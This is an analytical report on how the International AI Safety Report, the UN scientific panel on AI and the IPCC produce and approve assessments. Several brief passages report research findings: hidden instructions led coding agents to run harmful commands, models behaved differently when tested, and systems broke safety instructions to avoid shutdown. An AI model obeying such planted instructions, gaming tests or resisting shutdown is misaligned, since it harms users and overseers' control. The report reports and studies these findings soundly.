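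Another pair of figures could lead even a careful official to think that AI progress had reversed. The October update says that leading AI systems could complete software and reasoning tasks that take a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year before. The February edition puts the figure for coding tasks at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes. The October figure is for tasks that an AI completes half the time, while the February one is for tasks it completes "reliably", which is a stricter standard.

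### Bengio on disagreement and bias

At the Delhi summit, Bengio said that when scientists who disagree write for governments, they should include only what they are totally sure of, especially if policymakers will act on it (transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). He added that people have many opinions about AI, partly because the technology affects their interests. He said that he may be biased too, and that this is why a group has to check each claim.

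This standard makes the report hard to attack, but a document that includes forecasts can't follow it literally. The second edition uses four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. Nobody can be sure which will happen, but the writers can state confidently that experts disagree, and the rules require them to explain where and why. This gives negotiators an accurate account of the disagreement, but they still have to decide whether to prepare for the fastest scenario.

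Bengio's remarks on pressure from governments have been more general. In the forewords to the interim version and the first edition, he wrote that it was important to him that Britain agreed to the writers' "complete independence". He didn't say whether anyone had tested that agreement.

### One host government

Britain has an unusually large part in a report meant to belong to many countries. It commissioned the report, holds the copyright and publishes it in its science ministry's research series. The ministry's chief scientific adviser sat on the panel in 2025, and a British minister has written a foreword to every edition. Britain's AI Security Institute employs the staff who coordinate the edits, and it also tests models, so the report covers the institute's own field.

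Bengio's authority over the text is the main safeguard. Sharing the secretariat with Mila also helps, although Mila is Bengio's own institute. There is no public sign that British officials have changed a finding, but the drafts aren't public, so a change would probably go unseen. Britain has more obvious power over whether the work continues, and so far it has kept supporting the report, including after a change of government in 2024.

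Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and others examined this arrangement in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), while the first edition was still in progress. The study credits the British-led report with achieving a lot quickly but notes its narrow scope, limited set of participants and short initial mandate. It proposes a UN process on AI's broad effects in parallel with an independent report on the risks of advanced AI.

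Governments have since ended up with a similar arrangement, in which the UN has its own panel and the Safety Report has narrowed its subject to complement it. Tanner and colleagues note that Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so the two are not fully separate. The overlap should help them avoid duplicating work, but it gives one scientist a leading role in both of the main assessments that governments receive.

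### Too narrow, or too technical?

The first edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second dropped them to focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. Bengio and colleagues explain the change by saying that policymakers most need help where the science is least settled, and that other bodies, including the UN Panel, can cover the rest.

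The first reason is convincing for a report with limited pages. The second depended on work that did not yet exist, because the UN General Assembly appointed its panel only in the month the second edition came out. For several months, a delegation mainly concerned with biased AI had no replacement for the source it had lost. The change also went against part of what Seoighe had asked for in 2024.

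Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the report, defended its range in Delhi. She said she stays involved because it still covers risks other than catastrophes, such as job losses, manipulation and people's loss of control over their own decisions. In her view, these harms could add up and threaten democracy. The second edition is narrower than the first, but it does have chapters on work and human autonomy.

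In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the Dutch researcher Roel Dobbe instead criticized the first edition for focusing too much on technical ways to reduce risk. He pointed out that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. Engineers have long known that a machine can work exactly as designed and still cause an accident because of how people use it or what it is connected to.

The second edition partly addresses this objection. Its last chapter, formerly "Technical approaches to risk management", is now called "Risk management". It has new sections on institutions and on how society can recover from harm. The team lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers. He may have influenced the change, though other reviewers had probably asked for something similar.

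### Whose evidence?

The report can summarise only published research. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most evaluations are only in English and so may overestimate what AI can do in other languages. Adding reviewers from more countries helps the team notice such gaps, but researchers still have to run the missing tests.

The report's writers are also less geographically varied than its reviewers. Of the second edition's 33 writers, apparently only Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing group Concordia AI, works for an organisation outside Europe and North America. Experts from Brazil, Kenya or Indonesia mostly see a draft after others have chosen its structure and main sources.

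Companies supply much of the report's evidence, and the writers can hardly avoid relying on them. Two of the seven key developments in the second edition rest largely on what developers have reported. One is that AI is helping criminals and state-linked groups with cyberattacks. The other is that tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

The International AI Safety Report marks company sources with an asterisk. In the interim version, 21 of the first 50 references have one, although many of those are product descriptions. The rule covers anything an AI company publishes itself, and papers not yet accepted by a journal or conference if at least half their authors work for an AI company. It misses some company research, so the asterisks understate how much of the evidence comes from companies. For example, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has no asterisk,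 presumably because it appeared in a conference's proceedings.

### Nobody has to reply

No government has a duty to respond to the Safety Report, even to say which findings it rejects. The report also makes no recommendations, so governments have nothing specific to accept or refuse. Nelson said in Delhi that she hoped sound evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines", but agreed that the report should not tell them what to do. She noted that its sections end with some pointers for policymakers.

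Bengio supports the ban on recommendations but thinks a step is missing between the science and the decision. In Delhi he suggested that natural and social scientists could set out reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each without choosing one. A government would find it harder to ignore a list of options than a summary of research, because people could ask which option it had picked. But deciding which options are reasonable is partly a political judgement, and governments that now leave the wording to Bengio might want a say in the list.

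## How does the United Nations scientific panel reach its findings?

The UN Panel has 40 members, two of whom are co-chairs. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, can settle disputes over the wording of the International AI Safety Report himself, but outsiders don't know what happens when Panel members disagree. Governments voted the members in but do not approve what they write. The Panel published its first report in July 2026, after roughly three months of work.

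### What governments agreed in 2025

World leaders promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, a technology agreement they adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325, created the panel on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.

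Each year the panel must write a report that summarises research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it should help governments decide without telling them what to do. The panel presents this report at the Global Dialogue. It can also publish short briefs, as it did on AI agents in September 2026. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear its views.

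Successive drafts show where governments disagreed. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to experts nominated by member states. The next version, of 17 July 2025, left this out, and the final text restored it.

The political process that the Panel informs weakened over the same weeks. In June, the drafters wanted governments to adopt a resolution on AI governance that took account of the first two Global Dialogues. In July this became a declaration, and by August it was only a set of "common understandings".

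The Panel relies on existing research, so it can't test a model itself and has to use evidence that others choose to publish. In response to the first draft, the International Chamber of Commerce asked for a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research (ICC, 2025). A later draft refers to "existing research" (United Nations, 2025), as does the final text. The request may have led to this wording, but scientific assessments nearly always work this way, so the drafters may have chosen it without prompting.

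### Why the resolution has no rules of procedure

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In his June 2026 article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the developing countries argued for a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries, he writes, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

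Nearly everyone agreed on keeping big technology companies at a distance from the Panel. Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own influence on it. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for shrinking donations, fight over who is responsible for AI, and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. So governments wanted UN staff to handle only administration and logistics. They also preferred staff from many agencies, without the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, although other agencies contribute staff.

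Governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, and Oweke says they adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The resolution doesn't specify how the Panel should choose evidence, review drafts or settle disputes. In the equivalent bodies for climate and biodiversity, a plenary of member governments decides these matters. The Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules and then apply them.

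Oweke negotiated for one side, but delegates' public statements on the day the resolution passed fit this account. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the developing countries' spokesman said they had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up their core priorities. The European Union's speaker stressed the Panel's scientific independence, which is closer to what the resolution delivered.

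The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an advisory council that could amend a report's language and approve the final version, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The aim was to win political support. Governments did not adopt the proposal, so the council could not vote on the scientists' wording, but the scientists also had no procedure for approving the final version.

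### Forty members and a vote

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to its *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

The General Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), an account from a UN information centre, reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

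The American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Panel had not yet written anything, so this was an objection to the UN dealing with AI at all. The United States had changed its position since August, when it let the founding resolution pass without a vote but demanded one on a different text at the same meeting. Two Americans still sit on the Panel, but an American diplomat who dislikes a finding can say that the United States has opposed the Panel since the day its members were named.

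Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the member Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

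### How the members wrote the report

The Panel first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. It then held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, according to the closing pages of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The Panel says its members gathered in Madrid in April. Ressa told reporters at the launch that they wrote the report in "about a month and a half", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The report came out on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

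Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, which was meant to protect the Panel's independence. The report lists nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, including three from UNESCO and two each from the International Telecommunication Union and the UN human rights office. Rapporteurs usually record and write up a group's discussions, but the report doesn't explain what these nine did or whether they too answered to the Panel.

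The named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Spain had also co-led the negotiations on the resolution. The report gives no amounts and doesn't separate money from help in kind.

The report contains some errors that reflect how quickly it was produced. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. A later chapter says that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, so the summary changes the year and makes an American figure look global. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where they presumably meant "unanimous".

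More seriously, the account of the process mentions no outside reviewers and treats wider consultation with experts as a later step. By contrast, dozens of outside organisations reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. However, the Panel called its report preliminary, and a longer review would have delayed it past the meeting it was meant to inform.

### What counts as "broad consensus"?

According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa instead called it "the minimum we all agree on". She said that 40 people from different backgrounds settle on positions near the centre, and that the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation.

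The disclaimer suggests that the 40 members did not all agree on everything. Some findings may therefore have been included despite a member's doubts, and readers can't tell which ones. The report also doesn't specify how many members must agree for a consensus to be broad, so the number could be 38 or 25.

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized the Panel's report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). One of their main complaints is that the report smooths over scientific disagreement, even though the Panel's job includes recording it.

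The chapter on economics presents growth forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. It also contrasts American evidence of falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish evidence of almost no effect.

The complaint is much stronger for the chapter on AI science, which says that the field is moving towards agents that work in networks "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". It mentions shortages of energy and data but doesn't describe a future in which progress stops. At the launch, Bengio told reporters that nobody knows what AI will be able to do six months from now. He said that some researchers think progress has already levelled off, though he saw no evidence for that, and he called self-improvement "just one plausible scenario". Although he also said that the report emphasizes this uncertainty, the chapter on AI science doesn't. The 2026 Safety Report, which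 he also chairs, used four scenarios.

### What the Panel found about safety

Much of the report is about health, farming, schools, jobs, languages and human rights. Its first safety warning is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to test them. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests, and many tests are now so easy that they can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

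AI agents make all of this harder. In the report, attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Agents beat human researchers at AI research tasks that take up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The members describe these results as a minimum because models have improved since. They add that having a person approve an agent's work at the end of a process does not automatically make it safer.

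The panel is more cautious about biological weapons. It says that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop them, but lists the size of the danger among the questions it can't yet answer with confidence.

The "evidence dilemma" ties these findings together. Governments need evidence before they make rules, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Suppose a government waits two years for a study of whether a new kind of agent causes accidents. By then, companies may have built the agents into banks and power grids, and the study will describe models that nobody uses any more. Acting at once is also risky, since a rule based on a guess may ban something harmless or miss the real danger.

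Ressa said that policy fails if it waits for evidence and also if it acts without it. The dilemma leaves open which mistake a government should risk. Guterres, introducing the report that morning, addressed only the first, telling governments "do not wait". He isn't a member of the Panel and was free to give that advice, but a delegate could easily mistake it for one of the Panel's findings.

The Panel took the dilemma from the 2026 Safety Report, which also supports the point that developers know more than everyone else. A minister who reads both documents will see the same warning twice and may think that two groups of scientists reached it separately.

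The panel's most alarming finding, in the executive summary, is that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking" and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. In the governance chapter, the members write more mildly that the methods "remain underdeveloped". They cite only *Corrigibility* there, a 2015 paper about designing machines that let people correct them or switch them off, which is too old to show how well today's methods work.

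The finding is still probably right, and the AI Security Institute's December results on monitoring support it. But a sceptical delegate who checked the Panel's source would have reason to complain.

A caveat about deception also appears in the summary but is missing from a later passage. The summary says that AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown "in laboratory settings". The later passage says that deception is "increasingly observed in practice" and cites lying to avoid a shutdown as evidence, without mentioning a laboratory.

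Small differences like these matter because many delegates will see only the summary. The Panel's website has the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French.

### No military AI

The Panel is not allowed to study military AI. The June 2025 draft said only that the resolution itself did not deal with military uses. In July, negotiators extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The Panel's members quote those words to explain why they left out autonomous weapons and other military applications.

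The Panel's limit to non-military matters excludes subjects on which diplomats could use a neutral source. The United States and China have talked about keeping people in charge of nuclear launches and of military decisions that involve AI, but the Panel can't assess whether a human supervisor in those settings would notice an AI system's mistake in time. The members also read the limit as excluding military chemical and biological dangers. They can therefore study the risk of a terrorist using an AI model to design a germ, but not the risk of a state weapons programme using the same model to do so.

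The line between civilian and military uses is just as awkward for hacking. The report has a two-page box on the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and exploit software flaws. An army could use that ability as easily as a criminal could, but the panel's members can discuss only the civilian uses.

The restriction probably helped the resolution pass without a vote, since governments guard military matters closely. The report also states the restriction clearly, so readers at least know what is missing.

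### Who has declared what?

Tucker and colleagues' central objection is that the Panel asks readers to trust it without giving them the means to check whether it deserves that trust. The report names the donors but not what they gave or on what conditions, and it contains no declarations of the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say that these omissions are not evidence of capture, but that outsiders would need the missing information to rule it out.

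Candidates for the Panel had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they applied, and members must continue to disclose them. As UN "experts on mission", members are bound by UN conduct rules and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

Outsiders cannot see most of this. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, although it says donations should be public. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a conflict is serious enough for a member to step aside. Tucker and colleagues compare how other bodies handle disclosure. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of members' forms, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The climate panel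 keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Private declarations are therefore not unusual, but neither the resolution nor the UN's account of the Panel's safeguards mentions a committee that checks the Panel's declarations.

Oweke's more specific worry is that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms, some of which have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Companies only comment on drafts of the Safety Report, whereas some of their employees are authors on the Panel. The four can't outvote the other 36, if the Panel votes at all, but the others may defer to them on questions that only a few members understand, such as how developers test a model before release. Publishing the four members' interests and which chapters they worked on would have little downside, whereas removing them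 would deprive the Panel of some of its practical knowledge.

The issue came back in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a donor doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. But a public register in July could have made the story less damaging, because readers would have learned of the ties from the Panel instead of a newspaper.

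The critics have interests too. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear below the article.

### Whose data and whose priorities?

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the Panel of inconsistency. The Panel warns that developers test their own products, but it relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them to show how fast AI is improving.

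They are partly right. Three of the report's six figures use data from Epoch AI, and the report's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months comes from METR. Neither organization is a developer, and Tucker and colleagues blur a useful distinction by calling them "developer-adjacent". METR depends on companies for access to some models, but its staff run their own tests.

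The box on Mythos is a better example. Its only sources on the model's performance are Anthropic, which built Mythos, and Mozilla, which used it to find flaws in the Firefox browser. According to the box, Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Epoch AI published a more sceptical review in June, after the members had stopped collecting data. Epoch AI doubted the model's ability to find flaws, which is the ability the box stresses most.

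The members had few sources other than company evidence on a model that most people couldn't use. They could still have marked that evidence, as the Safety Report does with asterisks.

Some evidence also comes from the members' own publications. A diagram explaining why language models write fluent falsehoods is from an article co-written by panel member Bernhard Schölkopf. This overlap is hard to avoid when a panel recruits leading researchers, but it is another reason to explain how the members chose which studies to use.

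Critics have a weaker case against the report's choice of topics than against the Panel's method. Tucker and colleagues say that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophe first and gives little attention to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that these priorities match the interests of some prominent members. But only two of the eight main evidence sections are mainly about testing and controlling advanced AI. The others cover subjects such as unequal access, neglected languages, false information and children's rights. The summary and the press conference did give catastrophe a prominent place.

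Critics of the panel's method have a good case. The members say they chose "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but they don't explain how they decided what was pressing. A government that cares most about jobs or farming can't tell whether the members considered its concern fairly and left it out, or whether nobody raised it.

### A definition with no people in it

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition described a system that people design to operate with some autonomy and that works towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases, and the EU's AI law restored the one about design. The Panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio argues that such wording makes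 AI seem to act by itself, and that governments may copy the omission into their policies.

He acknowledges that the members elsewhere blame harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". They also write that companies control decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that persuasive AI is "engineered, not inevitable". A fair reader of the whole report would not conclude that nobody is responsible for AI. But diplomats often copy a definition from a document without the surrounding text, so a careless definition can do more harm than a careless paragraph elsewhere in the report.

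The definition leaves out both a system's designers and its objectives. Leaving out the objectives is arguably the bigger problem for safety, because the definition then can't cover alignment, which concerns what a system's objectives are. Adding half a sentence about who sets the objectives would fix this without weakening any of the Panel's warnings.

Salvaggio also suggests that Bengio's warnings about extinction serve as free advertising for AI companies. Perhaps they do, but that doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

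### Recommendations that got in anyway

A reporter at the launch asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to test models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He said that people who had watched governments argue over climate summaries had advised keeping science and policy clearly separate. Ressa said that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it made no recommendations.

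The separation isn't as clean as they described. The report states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. It also says the most urgent change in governance is to move from policing content to regulating how systems are designed. Many people would agree with both, but they are recommendations, and a government that opposes regulation could fairly object to finding them in a scientific assessment.

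Two other passages favour the UN. One describes a UN-based platform as a "promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The other says that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help" poorer countries. Oweke had warned about UN agencies promoting their own mandates, and staff from several of those agencies worked on the report, though the members may have reached these views by themselves. The drafts have not been published, so outsiders cannot tell where the passages came from.

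Tucker and colleagues propose remedies for most of these problems. The Panel could publish its method for reaching conclusions, summaries of its meetings and its replies to expert comments. It could also state how confident it is in each finding and describe members' competing views. Governments and the UN could pool donations so that no country pays for a particular piece of work, and separate the scientists from a secretariat that has its own policy role. Publishing the rules would not make members more guarded in discussion, though publishing meeting records might.

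The Panel is not known to have published any rules of procedure since Britain asked for them in February. Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms in the session that opens that September. If the members still haven't explained by then how they settle disagreements, the governments that wanted more control in 2025 will have a good argument for writing the rules themselves.

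## Does government approval of scientific summaries help or distort?

If governments wrote rules for the UN Panel, many would look first to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its 195 member governments must agree on every sentence of the summaries that scientists write for policymakers. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel uses this line-by-line approval. Research on the IPCC suggests that approval seldom makes a summary false and sometimes makes it clearer, but governments use it to remove findings about what particular countries ought to do.

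### How the IPCC works

In each IPCC cycle, three working groups write reports on the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it. A shorter synthesis report then combines the three. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* puts the scale at 782 authors, 66,000 journal articles and almost 200,000 review comments. A cycle typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*.

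Governments first agree on each report's outline. They and other organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts elected by governments chooses among them. The chosen scientists write the report and revise it through several rounds of comments from experts and governments. They also draft a summary of about 30 pages, which governments review in writing and then meet to approve.

*The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter based on interviews and on watching the approval sessions, describes how they work. A session lasts about five days and usually runs through at least one night. The chair projects a paragraph on a screen, and delegates who object must propose different words. The scientists who wrote the paragraph sit beside the chair and can refuse any proposal that doesn't fit the full report. When delegates can't agree, a few of them leave the hall with the scientists to look for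 wording everyone can accept. The full report doesn't go through this process.

No government has a formal veto, but one that keeps objecting has much of the same power, because a session that is running out of time can often finish only by dropping the disputed sentence. The rules ask members to do their best to reach consensus and let a government that still disagrees put its view on record. In 1995, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it was about to become the only country named in a footnote.

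The authors' right to refuse wording protects a summary against false statements but not against changes of emphasis. Suppose governments were approving a summary about AI that included the British institute's finding that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. A delegate proposes changing "every" to "most", and the authors refuse because that is untrue. The delegate then asks to add that newer models took the testers much longer. That is true, so the authors have little reason to refuse. The addition makes the sentence more informative but also less worrying to a minister.

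### What changes between draft and final text

The most thorough count of these changes is in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). It compares the draft that governments had reviewed with the final text for all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth cycles, which governments approved between 2007 and 2014. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%.

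They also classified all 886 revisions to one of the eight, the 2014 summary on the effects of climate change. The scientists made 598 of them before the session, largely in response to governments' written comments, and 288 during it. The researchers gave most revisions two purposes from a list of eleven. Before the session, the most common purposes were clarity (20%) and scientific rigour (18%). During it, they were relevance to policy and more complete coverage, such as extra examples (15% each). Only 6% of the purposes during the session concerned how heavily to qualify a statement.

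These figures count against the idea that delegates spend the week weakening the science. But Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the group that wrote this summary, so the researchers were partly judging their own work. Counting changes also gives a new example the same weight as a change from "very likely" to "likely", which could matter far more. And the summary came from one of the calmer sessions.

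Two other sessions were much more tense. For every 100 words in the draft, 47 were deleted from the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change and 33 from the 2014 summary on limiting climate change, compared with 7 to 17 in the other six summaries. Mach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tension had caused the deletions. The authors' heavy rewriting just before the session might have annoyed the delegates instead.

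Controversial findings usually stayed in the summary, often at greater length. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage in the 2013 science summary about the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. *Changing climate change*, a study of that idea, reports that the passage was among the last that governments approved. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapter had heard rumours that the passage would meet resistance and had prepared the chapter accordingly. The approved passage was 90% longer than the draft version.

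The skill of the chair and the mood in the room also affect the result. Drafts of two of the 2014 summaries had a box on the climate convention's central aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Governments discussed the box in the first summary at length and approved a version that was a third longer. Seven months later, they deleted the box from the other.

### Berlin, April 2014

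The best-known deletions happened in Berlin, where governments met to approve the summary on limiting climate change and removed charts of greenhouse gas emissions that grouped countries by region or income. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required only developed countries to cut their emissions, and governments were then negotiating its successor, which they adopted in Paris in 2015. The charts by income drew attention to the rapid growth of emissions in middle-income countries, which raised the question of whether those countries should take on obligations too.

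Rich countries had asked in their written comments for more emphasis on present and future emissions. Several developing countries with fast-growing economies wanted to keep the Kyoto division and stress historical emissions, for which rich countries bore more of the responsibility. A small group of delegates and authors worked on the problem for three days but did not agree, and the charts were removed. Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten panels within other figures as lost, while *The Politics of Approval* counts four figures and all the related paragraphs. Governments also cut a section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233.

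Nobody had shown that the charts were wrong, but some countries objected to the income groups in them. They said openly that they objected because they expected policymakers to use the summary in the negotiations on the new agreement.

Some of the authors published the missing figures in the journal *Science*, and one posted the deleted section on a personal blog. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, noted the range of views on the dispute in that issue of *Science*. One group of authors wanted scientists to foresee such disputes by working more closely with governments rather than being better insulated from them. The figures were available to anyone who looked, but a minister who read only the approved summary would have found nothing false in it and no sign that anything was missing.

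This was distortion by omission, and the same thing could happen with AI. The equivalent of the Berlin charts would be a table showing how well American and Chinese models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. Both governments would have reason to object, and a delegate could fairly argue that the tests weren't comparable. A general sentence about the weakness of safeguards would be much more likely to be approved.

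### Consensus as something people make

Governments approved the synthesis of that cycle's reports in Copenhagen in the last week of October 2014. About 450 people attended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) uses ethnography, which relies on close observation of people at work, to study how the synthesis came about.

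De Pryck examines how the procedure, visual material and rhetoric of the sessions produced the consensus. Delegates and authors have to build a text they can all accept, rather than simply find out what everyone already believes. Countries that negotiate as a bloc at the climate talks also coordinate to some extent in the approval sessions. The Copenhagen summary, which lost its box on dangerous interference, still grew by 35%.

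An approved sentence is evidence that its authors found it consistent with the research and that no government objected strongly enough to stop it. Readers can't easily tell how much the authors and the governments each shaped the wording. A finding may be vague because the science is uncertain or because two delegations disagreed.

The outcome also depends on which governments take part in the discussion. *The Politics of Approval* estimates that about 30 of the roughly 100 governments at a typical session do most of the talking. In the last cycle, India, Saudi Arabia, the United States, and the European Union and its members made 59% of the recorded interventions. Many countries send a single delegate, who can't be in two small groups at once.

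Even so, approval gives more countries a say in the summaries. Authors from the United States, Germany and Britain made up about a third of those who drafted them in the last two cycles. For many developing countries, the approval session is the main chance to question how scientists from richer countries have framed the problem. Caribbean island states used the session heavily in the last cycle, often to support the authors.

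Large emitters use the approval process too. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC Summary for Policymakers* cites the official record of the 2023 synthesis session as evidence that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message. In the session on limiting climate change a year earlier, Saudi Arabia asked seven times to add the word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. The word limits a sentence to emissions that are not captured, leaving room for continued fossil fuel use. The summary from that earlier session grew from 31 pages to 53.

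### Does approval bind anyone?

The main argument for approval is that a government can't easily dismiss a finding it has agreed to. Mach and colleagues argue that this joint ownership makes the summaries more influential than the full reports. Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A* that some people credit the 2013 and 2014 reports with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal.

However, approval binds governments only loosely. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but at the climate talks that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. A country's politicians also may not know the findings that its delegates approved. British officials helped to approve the latest summaries, yet the study of UK parliamentarians found that they underestimated how soon global emissions need to peak.

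Approval probably has its greatest effect on the officials who attend. They spend a week questioning the scientists, and many of them also negotiate at the climate talks. Someone negotiating an AI agreement would be much harder to mislead after a week of asking testers why two laboratories got different results. But governments could arrange that questioning without giving anyone control over the text.

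### Six failures to agree on a date

Governments also run the IPCC by consensus, including its budget and timetable, and since 2024 this has caused more trouble than the wording of any summary. The current cycle began in July 2023. In January 2024 governments agreed to publish its synthesis report in 2029, but they have been unable to agree on when the three working group reports should appear.

The argument is about the Paris Agreement's second "global stocktake", a review of progress that ends at the climate summit in November 2028. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then. Opponents, including Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya, argue that a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour and give more countries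 time to take part.

That argument has some merit. In an older IPCC survey, 6 of 19 developing and transition countries had not reviewed any of the reports in question, and a faster schedule would hardly help them. But an oil-exporting country also benefits if the stocktake goes ahead without the reports, and outsiders can't tell which reason matters more to any one government.

The sixth failure came in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, two of which would finish in the autumn of 2028 and two in 2029 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even the fastest option would deliver only the first of the three reports in time. The session ran past its planned end, and many delegates from poor countries and small islands had to leave. The IPCC then suspended the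 session (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*).

By then the budget had become part of the dispute, because some governments objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one timetable. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. Governments met again online in early December and approved a partial budget, but put off the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make an online meeting difficult. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten took part, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

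In the IPCC's press release, IPCC chair Jim Skea said he was encouraged by the constructive tone. Skea also called the budget a "severe compromise". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, calling the press release "optimistic" and even "misleading". Vautard agreed that the work could go on, but "under very difficult conditions".

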